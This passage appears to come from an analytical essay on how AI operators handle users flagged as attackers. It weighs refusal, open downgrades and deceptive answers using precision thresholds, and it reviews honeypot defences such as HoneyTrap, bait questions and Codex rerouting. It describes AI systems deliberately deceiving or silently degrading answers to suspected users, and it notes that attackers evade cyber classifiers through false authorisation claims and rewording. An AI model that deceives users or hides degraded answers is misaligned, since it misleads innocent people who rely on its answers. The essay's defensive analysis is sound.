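Believing the claims causes errors too, because attackers can make the same claims. In the example at the start of this section, the detector wrongly flags 1,200 security professionals and catches 90 of 100 attackers. Suppose the operator tells the model to clear anyone who claims to be authorised, and 40% of the professionals make that claim. The number of wrongly flagged professionals falls to 720. If 10% of attackers make the claim, the detector still catches 81 of them. But attackers can learn that the claim works, and once 90% of them make it, the detector catches only 9,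 while still flagging the 720 professionals who didn't think to mention their job.

At first, professionals make the claim four times as often as attackers, so it is evidence of innocence. By the end, attackers make it more than twice as often as professionals, so it is evidence of guilt. Any likelihood ratio that an operator measures for a stated credential may hold only until attackers learn how the model treats it. If the operator ignores the claims instead, security doesn't suffer, but the model flags all 1,200 professionals, including the 480 who made the claim truthfully.

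A model might test the claim with technical questions. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a user claimed to be the model's developer. Llama wrote a technical test, marked the answers and accepted the claim, but the user gained no extra permissions. ChatGPT also wrote questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Claude refused to run a test. An experienced attacker would pass such a test more easily than a first-year student, so a model that relied on it could clear the attacker and flag the student.

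*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* concludes that proof of identity has to come from outside the conversation. Anthropic is setting up access programmes for biologists that rely on such proof, but a novelist or a curious reader has no credential to check.

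## Choosing between refusing, openly downgrading and deceiving

Some novelists and curious readers will be flagged however the operator collects its evidence, so the operator needs a response it can defend when the flag is wrong. On the example service, which has 100 attackers in a million conversations, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users. The operator can refuse all the flagged users, openly give them a weaker model or a limited answer, or deceive them. It can't deceive only the attackers, because it doesn't know which users they are.

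### When deception pays

Suppose the operator refuses flagged users and is thinking of deceiving them instead. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is an attacker, which is the detector's precision. Let b be what the operator gains by deceiving an attacker instead of refusing him, and h the harm of deceiving an innocent user instead of refusing him, both in the same unit, such as dollars or hours. Deception pays if the expected gain is larger than the expected harm:

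p × b > (1 − p) × h

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > h ÷ (h + b)

If b and h are equal, the flag has to be right more often than wrong. If b is nine times h, a precision above 10% is enough. In the example, precision is 8.3%, so the detector flags about 11 innocent users for every attacker and b has to be at least 11 times h. With a false-positive rate of 1%, precision falls to 0.9% and b has to be at least 111 times h.

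The most common mistake in using this formula is to set b to the full damage an attack would do. Suppose an attacker wants help with a crime that would do $1 million of damage. He has a 3% chance of getting that help by asking in another way if the assistant refuses, and a 2% chance if it deceives him. Deception then prevents an expected $10,000 of damage that refusal would not, so b is $10,000. If h is $500, the threshold is 4.8%, and deceiving is better than refusing at 8.3% precision. If h is $1,000, the threshold is 9.1%, and refusing is better. If the attacker has a 3% chance either way, b is zero and deceiving is no better than refusing at any precision, even if the crime would do $1 billion of damage.

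There are reasons to expect b to be above zero. A refused attacker knows that his request failed and can reword it or try another company's model, while a deceived one may stop looking. He may also reveal more of his methods if he keeps talking. But if he can easily test the answer, he soon finds out that it is false, as when fake malware fails the first time he runs it.

Deception works better on attackers when a false answer is slow or expensive to test, but innocent users can't easily test it either. If an operator picks subjects where attackers will believe a false answer for months, innocent researchers will too, so the benefit of deceiving attackers and the harm to innocent users tend to rise together.

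The same method can compare an open downgrade with a refusal. Let g be what an innocent user gains from a limited answer, and c the harm an attacker can do with it. The downgrade is better if (1 − p) × g is larger than p × c, that is, if p is below g ÷ (g + c). Low precision counts against deception but in favour of an open downgrade. At a precision of 8.3%, the limited answer is better than a refusal unless the harm an attacker can do with it is more than 11 times the benefit to an innocent user.

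An assistant might explain to a malware analyst in general terms how a program hides, and tell him that it has left out working code. This could save him an hour and give an attacker little that he couldn't find in a textbook. If the subject is a biological weapon, even a partial answer to an attacker could lead to enormous harm, so refusing is better however rare attackers are.

### Rowe's model for deceiving intruders

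Neil Rowe studied a similar choice for operating systems in *A Model of Deception during Cyber-Attacks on Information Systems* (2004). He proposed that a computer under attack should give the intruder "generic excuses", such as that the network is down. He thought the system should first be fairly sure it is under attack, except on honeypots, which have no legitimate purpose and can deceive visitors all the time. But the system can't wait too long, because an intruder who is close to his goal tries harder to reach it.

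Rowe's condition for deceiving a user depends on r, the value of a legitimate user's goals divided by the value of an attacker's. It works out as p > r ÷ (1 + r), where p is the probability of an attack. When r is 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. In his example, someone connects to a computer just after a scan for ways into it. Rowe puts the chance of an attack at 20%, because a legitimate user may be logging in. This exceeds the 9% threshold, so his condition justifies deception, although four out of five people in this position would be innocent.

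A later version of the model includes how users react to the lie. In an example from *Planning Cost-Effective Deceptive Resource Denial in Defense to Cyber-Attacks* (Rowe, 2007), an intruder tries to install a rootkit, software that hides his control of a machine. If he succeeds, an administrator needs two hours to repair the damage. If the system falsely reports that the network is down, a legitimate user loses five minutes, because he can copy his files to a portable drive instead. Rowe assumes that 10% of attackers and 50% of legitimate users carry on after the lie.

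The lie then saves an average of 108 minutes per attacker (90% of two hours) and loses an average of 2.5 minutes per legitimate user (half of five minutes). The threshold is 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 108), or 2.3%, which is Rowe's result. A system that followed this rule could deceive more than 40 legitimate users for every attacker and still save more time than it lost.

However, Rowe compares lying only with letting the attack continue, and a system may also be able to simply deny the download. Suppose a plain denial would stop 80% of attackers, compared with 90% for the lie. The lie would then save only 12 more minutes per attacker than the denial. If it also delayed a legitimate user 2.5 minutes longer, perhaps because he waits for the network to recover instead of asking for permission, the threshold for lying would rise from 2.3% to 17%.

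Rowe gives several reasons why a false excuse can work better than a denial. The excuse also works against insiders who have permission to use the system, does less to discourage an attacker from repeating an attack that can't succeed, and leads the attacker to underestimate the defences. In *Finding Logically Consistent Resource-Deception Plans for Defense in Cyberspace*, Rowe adds that the attacker wastes time by continuing. These reasons support a positive b, but Rowe doesn't measure its size.

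Rowe's model can also justify deceiving a user because of what somebody else did. In another example in the 2007 paper, a new user logs in five minutes after a suspicious one has logged out. Attackers sometimes return under another name, so the model gives the new user a 19.5% chance of being malicious before he has done anything. That is above the threshold of about 7%, so Rowe considers the deception justified.

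Rowe's lies do limited damage when they reach a legitimate user. A user who is falsely told that the network is down can't transfer a file, but he isn't misled about his own work. But if an assistant gives the malware analyst a false answer, he may use it to decide which machines are safe.

An assistant may also have to tell more lies to protect the first one. Rowe advises that once a system has given an excuse, it should give the same excuse in every similar situation, because attackers notice contradictions. If the analyst asks a follow-up question about an invented hiding method, the assistant has to invent more details to stay consistent.

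### How HoneyTrap misleads suspected attackers

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of deception to language models. It uses four AI agents. One slows a suspected attacker down with delays and vague replies, while another gives technical-sounding answers that make him think he has almost succeeded. A third agent records his methods, and the fourth coordinates the rest.

HoneyTrap instructs its agents to help if a query is harmless and to mislead the sender if it appears malicious. Its targets are therefore users whom a model has judged to be attackers. The replies become more deceptive as suspicion grows.

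One of the published examples shows how an innocent person could be mistaken for an attacker. A user says that politicians should be accountable, then suggests investigating substance abuse among leaders, then proposes learning from historical leaders whose impairments affected their decisions. The estimated probability of malice rises from 0.09 to 0.34 to 0.55. In the test, the conversation was leading up to a request for a defamatory article, but a history student could easily write all three messages.

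Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on four models from 2023 and 2024. With HoneyTrap, 5.7% to 14.0% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 11.4% to 26.4% with the best competing defence on each model. They report that 53% to 67% of attack conversations contained at least one misleading reply. An AI judge decided which replies were misleading, so this doesn't show that any attacker believed them.

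These results don't establish that deceiving attackers is better than refusing them. HoneyTrap differs from the competing defences in both how it recognises attacks and how it responds to them. Li and colleagues didn't test a version that used the same agents to identify attackers but then refused them, which would come much closer to measuring b.

A second check in the same paper is less favourable to deception. Li and colleagues had human reviewers and another AI judge score conversations from HoneyTrap and its competitors. One competitor, Self-Reminder, uses a short instruction that reminds the model to behave responsibly. The AI judge put the attack success rate at 2% for Self-Reminder and 7% for HoneyTrap, while the human reviewers put it at 5% and 6%. The AI judge scored only 100 conversations, so small differences mean little, but these figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that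 HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success rate under every judge.

The HoneyTrap paper also claims that the system wastes attackers' resources, which it measures by the amount of text processed in a conversation. Longer replies could raise that figure without keeping an attacker busy longer. In his 2004 paper, Rowe warned against trying to maximise the time an attacker wastes, because an attacker who stays longer is more likely to recognise the deception and plan around it. For most attacks, he preferred to measure how likely the attacker is to give up.

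Half of HoneyTrap's 200 test conversations were innocent. Li and colleagues based 80 of those 100 on MT-Bench, a standard collection of writing, mathematics, coding and similar tasks, and 20 on another public collection. They didn't choose tasks that resemble attacks, so the test contains few, if any, innocent users who could be mistaken for attackers, such as malware analysts.

The replies to the innocent users received average helpfulness scores from 7.06 to 8.39, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't harm normal conversations, but they don't give scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. They also don't report how many of the 100 innocent users received a misleading reply.

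Even if none did, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the example service would deceive 30,000 innocent users in order to deceive 90 attackers. Precision would be 0.3%, and b would have to be more than 330 times h.

### A gentler trap for people who copy models

The knowledge honeypot in *Let Them Steal* does much less to an innocent user. It targets attackers who copy a model by training another on its answers. When a user's suspicion score exceeds 0.6, the system still gives a correct answer but adds a sentence recommending a related idea from a list of 1,500 obsolete or marginal topics, such as humoral pathology, the ancient theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes illness.

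An automated copying program follows the recommendation, gets a true answer about humoral pathology, and finds similar topics to ask about. It uses up its questions on facts that won't help the copy. The deception is presenting those facts as relevant.

In tests with 500 questions, the copy agreed with the original model on an average of 44.0% of exam-style questions with no defence and 37.8% with the trap. Another defence, which detects suspicious patterns of questions and then limits the user's access, lowered agreement only to 43.6%. This is the paper's closest comparison with refusal, and it suggests a positive b, although the two systems also detect copiers differently. The gain may be small against a copier who adapts. On medical questions, the trap reduced agreement by 8.2 percentage points in the standard test but by only 1.1 points in the hardest one.

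*Let Them Steal* tested attackers and innocent users separately, so it gives no overall share of innocent users from which to calculate precision. The detector flagged none of 8,242 harmless questions and none of 500 simulated innocent sessions of 50 questions each. According to the published formula, it couldn't have flagged any of them, so these results are not strong evidence that it avoids false alarms.

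Every question starts with a score of 0.20. The score rises by 0.15 if the question is long, by another 0.15 if it contains a word such as "explain", and by an amount that grows with the number of questions in the session. A question tested on its own can therefore reach only about 0.50, and the fiftieth question in a session only 0.57, neither of which is enough to trigger the trap.

After about 70 questions, any long question that contains one of the words scores above 0.6. A student preparing for an exam might ask 100 questions in a session. The paper reports no false flags in simulations of such students, so the simulated questions must have been short, lacked those words, or not been scored with the formula. The formula also conflicts with the paper's report that the detector catches attackers at their fifth question, because the highest possible score by then is about 0.51. An operator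 would have to remeasure the false-positive rate before relying on it.

A high false-positive rate would matter less here than with HoneyTrap, because the student still gets a correct answer. He might waste ten minutes reading about humoral pathology. At 8.3% precision, the trap would catch about 11 innocent users for each attacker, and together they might lose 110 minutes. The trap would be justified if its benefit over refusing the attacker were at least as large as that loss.

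### What makes deception costly for innocent users

Refusals also harm innocent users, so h includes only the extra harm of deception. Suppose a malware analyst who is refused spends an hour finding the answer elsewhere. If the assistant deceives him instead, he saves that hour, but there is a one in ten chance that he leaves malware on the network, which takes his employer 100 hours to clean up. The expected loss is 10 hours instead of 1, so h is 9 hours. At 8.3% precision, deceiving an attacker would have to be worth about 100 hours more than refusing him.

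The harm can be much greater if other people rely on the answer. A nurse could use a false dose to treat a patient, and a programmer could put a false fix into software that thousands of people run. The operator usually doesn't know what a user will do with the answer, so it can't limit the harm by deceiving users only when a false answer would do little damage.

Deception also removes the user's reason to rephrase the question or try another service. HoneyTrap is designed to make suspected attackers believe they are making progress, so an innocent user may spend an hour on follow-up questions, give up, and blame himself for not understanding the answers.

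Deception also affects users whom the detector never flagged. If they know that the assistant sometimes gives false answers on purpose, they have reason to doubt every answer. Suppose that in 1% of the unflagged conversations on the example service, the user spends five minutes checking something he would otherwise have believed. That adds up to about 830 hours per million conversations, or more than nine hours for each of the 90 attackers. Some of that checking would be useful, since models also make honest mistakes.

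In a small survey, Rowe asked seven students and five staff at his school how likely it was that a computer was deceiving them. They gave an average probability of 0.32 for a report that the network was down and 0.54 for a report that the local network was down. These respondents may be unusually suspicious, since they were at a military school and were surveyed by a researcher who studies deception. But if ordinary users react at all similarly, they will suspect that many real faults are deceptions.

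In 2004, Rowe wrote that honest people tend to react more strongly to a trick than to an ordinary setback, and suggested giving false positives extra weight for this reason. Keeping the number of affected users low doesn't necessarily make deception acceptable. Anthropic soon abandoned the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, although it had said they affected only 0.03% of traffic.

### When the murderer at the door is probably a neighbour

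Researchers who build deceptive defences usually justify them by the harm they prevent. *Evaluating a Planning Product for Active Cyberdefense and Cyberdeception* (2023) describes occasional deception to reduce harm as acceptable under most theories of ethics. Rowe made the same argument in 2004, provided that the deceptions rarely catch legitimate users. At 8.3% precision, 91.7% of the people a system deceives are innocent, so it doesn't meet that condition if "rarely" refers to this share. It might if the word refers to the share of innocent users who are deceived, which is only 0.1%.

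The best-known case for lying to prevent harm comes from a 1797 exchange between Immanuel Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant. A murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. Kant held that you must not lie even to the murderer, and most people disagree. But the example stipulates that the visitor is a murderer, and Kant also discusses a person who can't avoid answering yes or no.

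Neither assumption holds for a flagged user. At 8.3% precision, about eleven in twelve flagged users are not attackers. The person answering the door also doesn't have to say yes or no. He can keep the door shut or first ask why the visitor wants to know, and an assistant can likewise refuse or ask a question.

Lying may still be justified when you don't know whether the visitor is the murderer. A neighbour who is told your friend is out may only have to come back tomorrow, but the same lie told to the murderer might save your friend's life. A small harm to eleven neighbours could be worth it if keeping the door shut would protect your friend less well. But if one of the neighbours has come to warn your friend about a gas leak, the lie could kill your friend. This is the same trade-off as in the threshold formula, and whether to lie depends on what innocent visitors need the truth for.

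People who think we owe each other honesty may reject this calculation. On their view, the murderer lost his claim to a truthful answer by trying to kill someone, but the neighbour has done nothing to lose his. Catching one more murderer doesn't compensate the neighbour for a lie that ruins his work. They might ask for the certainty a criminal court needs before it punishes a defendant. If that means 99%, the example detector falls far short.

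Societies accept many security measures that burden innocent people, but this is a better defense of open downgrades than of false answers. Airport staff search millions of passengers who are not terrorists, and those passengers know about the search and can complain if the staff treat them badly. Users can also complain about a downgrade if they are told about it, whereas a user who is deceived doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

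### One user or everyone who sends the message

If a model lies to a user because of a certain message, it will probably lie to other people who send similar messages, whereas a person who lies to a suspicious visitor is deciding about only that visitor. Anthropic's constitution says that copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes can compound.

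If p is right, weighing gain against harm gives the same result for one user as for many. For one user with an 8.3% chance of being an attacker, the expected gain is 0.083 × b and the expected harm is 0.917 × h. For 1,000 users who send the same message, 83 are attackers and 917 are innocent, so the gain is 83 × b and the harm is 917 × h. Both are 1,000 times the amounts for one user, so which is larger doesn't change.

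Thinking about all 1,000 users can still lead to a better decision. It makes the base rate hard to forget, because it raises the question of who the other 999 people are. It also brings in harms that hardly arise from a single case, such as lost trust and attackers learning to check the answers they get.

Deceiving suspected attackers exposes some innocent users to much more risk than others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 12% of innocent security professionals and 0.05% of everyone else. If asked in advance, most users might accept a small risk of being deceived in exchange for better protection. Security professionals would face 240 times the risk, and many would probably refuse. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that a person who wants to justify a lie should be able to defend it publicly to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. Decoy servers pass this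 test easily, because the operator can announce that it uses them without worrying legitimate users. A rule of giving false answers to suspicious questions is much harder to defend to security professionals, who have to ask such questions in their work.

The relevant group for estimating the base rate is everyone who would send the whole conversation in the same setting. Defining the group more broadly can make an attack seem less likely than it is. Few people who ask how a poison works are poisoners, but the proportion may be much higher among those who first name a neighbour and state a date for killing her. Even if nearly all of them are poisoners, the operator still has to show that a false answer protects the neighbour better than a refusal.

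### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic takes the policy approach in Claude's constitution by asking Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Claude can help with some tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

This exercise helps Claude decide whether and how much to help, but it doesn't give Claude permission to lie. The constitution's rule against lying and deception covers white lies and misleading impressions created with true statements. The latter would include a recommendation like the one in the knowledge honeypot, which is factually correct but meant to mislead. Anthropic doesn't make honesty an absolute rule for Claude but describes it as close to one, so a small advantage in the threshold formula would not be enough to justify deceiving a suspected attacker.

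Because Anthropic also rules out deceptive sandbagging, Claude can use an open downgrade but not hidden degradation.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar default that models shouldn't mislead users, either by saying things they know to be false or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A fake answer breaks the first part of this rule, and secretly weakening an answer appears to break the second, because a user who knew about it would trust the answer less. The default has exceptions, such as a game in which the user asks the model to lie.

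A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what the model helps with, but Anthropic limits how far the business can turn Claude against the product's users. Whatever the business's instructions, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. For instance, if a bank's assistant suspects a customer of planning fraud, it can decline to explain how the bank checks transfers, but it shouldn't make up a procedure.

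## Confirming a suspicion and correcting mistakes

If a flag is too weak to act on, the operator can gather more evidence about the flagged users. On the example service, the detector flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, a precision of 8.3%. If a second check flags 90% of those attackers and 1% of those innocent users, 81 attackers and about 10 innocent users remain flagged, and precision rises to 89%.

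Slightly improving the detector would raise precision far less than adding a second check. Raising its sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase precision only to 9.0%, and halving its false-positive rate would increase precision to 15%. To reach 89% precision without a second check, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 90,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 now.

The second check doesn't have to be especially good. Used alone on all million conversations, it would have a precision of 0.9%. It works here because the detector has already cleared almost all the innocent users, leaving odds of about 1 to 11 that a flagged user is an attacker. The check's likelihood ratio of 90 raises those odds to about 8 to 1. It also covers only 1,090 people, so it can be something slow, such as a human reading the conversation. However, it wrongly clears nine of the attackers the detector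 caught.

The 1% error rate has to hold for innocent users whom the detector has already flagged, and many of those are people like the malware analyst. If the operator asks the same model again, it may accuse 900 of the 1,000 a second time, which leaves precision at 8.3%. A check that clears half of the 1,000 raises precision only to 14%. The operator should test a second check on users the detector wrongly flagged, because testing it on a random sample of users would make the check look much better than it is.

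OpenAI monitors its coding tool, Codex, in two steps. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the first step detects questions about cybersecurity and the second assesses whether they are safe to answer. Both steps examine what the user typed, so a request that reads like an attacker's may fail both. Evidence that depends less on the wording has to come from other sources, such as the user's later actions or proof of identity.

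### Waiting for further signals

The simplest way to get more evidence is to wait. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008), acting on every alarm is expensive because most alarms are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper therefore calculates the best length of time to wait after an alarm before acting. It uses stochastic dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions when chance affects what happens after each one.

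The optimal policy is hard to use in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy, which looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than two kinds of rule that are common in practice: Bayes policies, which rely on the current probability of an attack, and m-strike policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

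Counting strikes works badly for users who keep triggering the same mistake. If malware analysts have a 10% chance of a false flag on each turn, about 59% of them would get at least three flags over 30 turns, so a three-strikes rule would still misjudge most of them.

Waiting for a flagged user's next turn can weaken a suspicion as well as strengthen it. Suppose that half of flagged attackers and 5% of flagged innocent users do something else suspicious on that turn. A user who does so has a 47% chance of being an attacker, up from 8.3%. If he does it again, and the second signal is independent of the first, the chance rises to 90%. If he does nothing suspicious on the next turn, the chance falls from 8.3% to 4.5%.

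Waiting for another signal is too dangerous when an attacker can do a lot of harm before it arrives. Let p be the precision, L the damage an attacker is expected to do during the wait, and s what an innocent user loses if the operator acts now. Acting now is better if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × s. At 8.3% precision, L has to be more than about 11 times s. If an early refusal costs an innocent user $50, the operator should act once an attacker is expected to do more than about $550 of damage before the next signal, and the damage from a single answer about a biological weapon could exceed any such limit.

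Some attacks on computer systems also move too fast to allow a long wait. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites threat reports about attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models carry out attacks. In some cases, they gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim.

An open downgrade eases this trade-off for a chat assistant, which can hold back working code and still see what the user asks next.

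### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask what the user is trying to do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to exploit it. The assistant could ask whose code it is and what the user will do with the results.

The answers may not change the odds much. Suppose 80% of innocent flagged users and 50% of attackers can give a convincing explanation. A user who gives one has a 5.3% chance of being an attacker, and a user who doesn't has an 18% chance. The answers may soon help even less, because attackers can copy published advice word for word. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide on Vaughan's personal blog, advises developers to state in their project files that the work has no offensive purpose, and to ask for a security review "so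 we can fix them before release" instead of simply asking for vulnerabilities.

But a question can be useful even if the assistant doesn't believe the answer, because it may lead to a request that is safe to grant to anyone. If the malware analyst explains that he needs to know which machines are infected, the assistant can help him search for traces of the program. An attacker gains little from that help, so the assistant no longer has to decide who is asking. OpenAI similarly advises users, on a help page about blocked content, to narrow a request to a defensive purpose and leave out exploit details that the purpose doesn't need, though it warns that new wording won't make a forbidden request acceptable.

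### Bait questions

In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) propose asking questions that tempt attackers to reveal themselves. Their system targets jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. It sorts each message into one of 13 sensitive subjects, such as malware or self-harm, and one of six stages, such as creating something or spreading it. A small Llama 3 model then writes a follow-up question on the same topic. They trained this model on user messages paired with questions that probe for dangerous intent.

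The bait contains no usable instructions, but it should make an attacker feel that he is making progress. A separate filter rewrites the assistant's main answer to remove anything the user could act on. The system then checks whether the user follows the bait, asks for finer detail or uses evasive wording, and treats these as evidence of intent.

In a test on GPT-4o with an automated multi-turn attack, the system defended against 98.05% of attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. Wu and colleagues define their main measure as the share of all requests, hostile and innocent, that the system handles correctly. But the test set contained no innocent conversations, so a system that refused everyone would have scored 100%. They haven't measured the effect on innocent users, though their abstract claims that the system preserves those users' experience. They describe the paper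 as a very simple preprint and promise larger experiments.

They also didn't test the filter without the bait. The filter removes dangerous detail from answers to all users, so it might account for most of the improvement by itself.

A language model judged whether the attacker had followed the bait, scoring 0 for clearly following it and 1 for ignoring or suspecting it. The average was 0.08, so the automated attacker nearly always followed the bait. Wu and colleagues propose combining this score, A, with a score F for how dangerous the reply is, using the formula 2AF ÷ (A + F). Lower is better on both scales, but the formula gives zero whenever either score is zero, so harmless bait that every attacker ignored would get a perfect result.

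An operator would need to know how often innocent users also follow the bait. If the assistant asks whether someone would like to know how these programs avoid detection, a malware analyst will probably say yes, and so will many curious readers. Suppose 90% of attackers and 30% of innocent flagged users follow it. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises precision from 8.3% to only 21%. Following the assistant's suggestion is also weaker evidence than making the same request unprompted.

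The bait misleads users before anyone has confirmed whether they are attackers. HoneyTrap becomes more deceptive as a user looks more suspicious, but Wu and colleagues use deception to find out whom to suspect. They want the bait to look like a weakness in the assistant's defences and the filtered answer to look like a partial one. They also allow the system to imitate signs that a user has got round its rules. For an innocent user who doesn't know that the filter removed something, this is a form of hidden degradation.

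A plain question, such as whether the user wants to detect a technique or reproduce it, might reveal almost as much without misleading anyone. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches.

### Decoys for intruders

Roh and colleagues built a honeypot for web applications that tries to confirm a suspicion before it deceives anyone on a large scale. Before deployment, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents study the application's source code. One lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. The other designs fake pages, fake access points for software, and honeytokens, which are false passwords or keys whose later use identifies an attacker.

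A program called a router then tracks each visitor. It marks a visitor as a suspect if they send a request that contains a known attack pattern or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist. It marks them as a confirmed attacker if they use a honeytoken, visit a fake page, or send an attack pattern to one of the predicted targets. From then on, the router sends all their requests to an isolated copy of the application, where a successful attack does no damage to the real one.

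The defence worked well against the attackers in the tests. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the attacker, compromised 26 of 40 real applications with no honeypot and 5 with the basic version. Roh and colleagues had developed the defence on these applications. ARTEX compromised 20 of the same 40 without the honeypot and none with it, though only 31 of the runs with the honeypot were valid. On 20 new applications, ARTEX compromised 15 without the honeypot and none with it.

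In about half of the ARTEX runs with the honeypot, the attack succeeded on the copy. Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that blocked the same visitors, so the results don't show that deceiving attackers protects the application better than blocking them.

Decoys, meaning fake pages or access points, led to the confirmation in only 23 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic version. In the other 28, the router confirmed the attacker because he sent an attack pattern to a predicted target, a real part of the application. Innocent people have almost no reason to visit a hidden fake page, but a programmer might paste a line of database code into a real support form.

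Roh and colleagues tested innocent visits, but only with a program that followed links around the site. The router treated the program as a normal visitor in 115 of 117 runs. In the other two, both on an application whose broken links produced a burst of missing pages, the router classed it as suspect but never confirmed the suspicion. The program didn't log in, search or upload anything, so it couldn't trigger the mistakes that a person might by filling in a form.

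An extended version of the honeypot also confirms any suspect visitor as an attacker when they make a 20th request. On a site with broken links, this rule could confirm someone who just kept browsing.

A visitor wrongly confirmed as an attacker stays on the fake copy, because the router never moves anyone back. The copy has its own storage, so a customer could place an order there that never reaches the shop. Roh and colleagues advise operators to expect some false positives and keep a way to release people.

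A chat assistant has few places to put such a decoy, since innocent people may ask it about almost anything. An operator could plant a false API key where only a thief would find it, and treat anyone who uses it as a suspected thief. But the operator would learn nothing from this about a user who asks a suspicious question with their own key.

### Proving identity

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to let people do risky security work with fewer interruptions. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies can request access for a whole team. An invitation-only programme offers more permissive models.

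By November, the programme had become more specific. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a Daybreak Blue approval applies only to a particular person or service, model, product, and workspace or project. Specialist models require a separate approval, Daybreak Red, and verifying an identity isn't enough to get it.

Proof of identity is more independent of the conversation than an explanation is, because an attacker can't produce a passport just by typing. Suppose half of the innocent flagged users verify their identity, but only 2% of attackers do. A verified user then has about a 0.4% chance of being an attacker. Declining to verify is weak evidence of guilt. Those who don't verify are 500 innocent users and about 88 attackers, so the chance that one of them is an attacker rises only from 8.3% to 15%.

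It would be weaker still if many innocent users have good reasons to decline. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* complained that verification meant giving a government ID and a selfie video to an outside company, Persona. Approved users also don't automatically get zero data retention, which limits how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. An analyst who handles confidential files from a break-in at a client might therefore be unable to use the programme even if he is willing to verify his identity.

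On its help page, OpenAI invites applications from security professionals and organisations doing authorised work, and from biologists at approved organisations. This leaves out novelists and people learning about malware at home. A company that manages its employees' access can't extend that access to customers. OpenAI acknowledged that joining might not suit everyone.

Anthropic's verification programme for riskier security work has the same basic limits. A company can check a person's name, employer or permission to test a system, but these checks can't show what that person will do next.

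### How Codex users learned of the rerouting

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding tool in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. According to Mowshowitz's review, the company wasn't certain the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. As a precaution, it added classifiers to detect suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to an older model, GPT-5.2.

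On February 12, a paying user noticed that Codex had slowed down a lot that afternoon and that its answers felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced a reply. He posted the log entry on Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A commenter later reported that the problem had returned even though he had verified his identity.

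Users on OpenAI's forum complained too. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one wrote that OpenAI was taking the model away from people because of false alarms about cybersecurity. The post quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that affected users could regain access by verifying themselves and that the company planned to add notices throughout Codex.

OpenAI explained on its page for developers that classifiers could mistake legitimate work for suspicious activity, including work unrelated to security. It estimated that this affected a "very small portion" of traffic but did not say how many users were affected. It also announced that a test version of the command-line tool already had the notices and that the other versions would get them within days. Users could report mistakes with a feedback command. The checks applied to whole accounts, so one suspicious period could affect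 a user's later requests. OpenAI planned to judge most requests separately in future.

The logs showed the model's name, so OpenAI hadn't fully concealed the switch. But until the notices arrived, a user who didn't read logs had good reason to believe the model he selected was answering, so for him the effect was the same as hidden degradation. The Hacker News user found out because he noticed a change in speed and knew where to look. Others may have blamed the new model for the older one's mistakes.

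The notices didn't stop the false flags. Vaughan reports that by April users could see a banner about multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk, and that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent. He cites a user who was flagged while reorganising the interface of his own program. OpenAI staff thanked people for such reports and said the reports would help tune the classifier.

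OpenAI later described a different procedure for GPT-5.6 on its help page. The user sees that an extra safety check is running and can choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. According to the page, a notice doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules. But many recent requests that look risky can trigger checks on everything the account sends, including requests about other subjects. A thumbs-down doesn't lift these checks. Someone who is repeatedly blocked by mistake has to contact support with the exact message, the time and, if possible, the request's identification number.

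OpenAI can temporarily cut off developers who reach its models through the API, and their software then receives an error code. If a business labels its individual users, human review and warnings come before OpenAI cuts one off. Anyone who wants access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. This is harsher than rerouting, but the developer at least knows what happened and can object.

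### Checking a rule in use

An operator with a rule for suspected attackers should regularly give experts a random sample of flagged conversations, mixed with unflagged ones so that the experts don't know which are which. If the experts judge that 16 of 200 flagged users were attackers, precision is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 13%. They should read only the part of each conversation that came before the flag, because what the user wrote afterward is partly a reaction to the system's own refusal, bait or false answer.

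Missed attackers are harder to count because the example service has only 10 among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. The operator can sample conversations about malware and other relevant subjects more heavily, then correct for the oversampling when it estimates the total number of missed attackers. It can also have its own testers send realistic attacks through ordinary accounts and count how many the detector flags.

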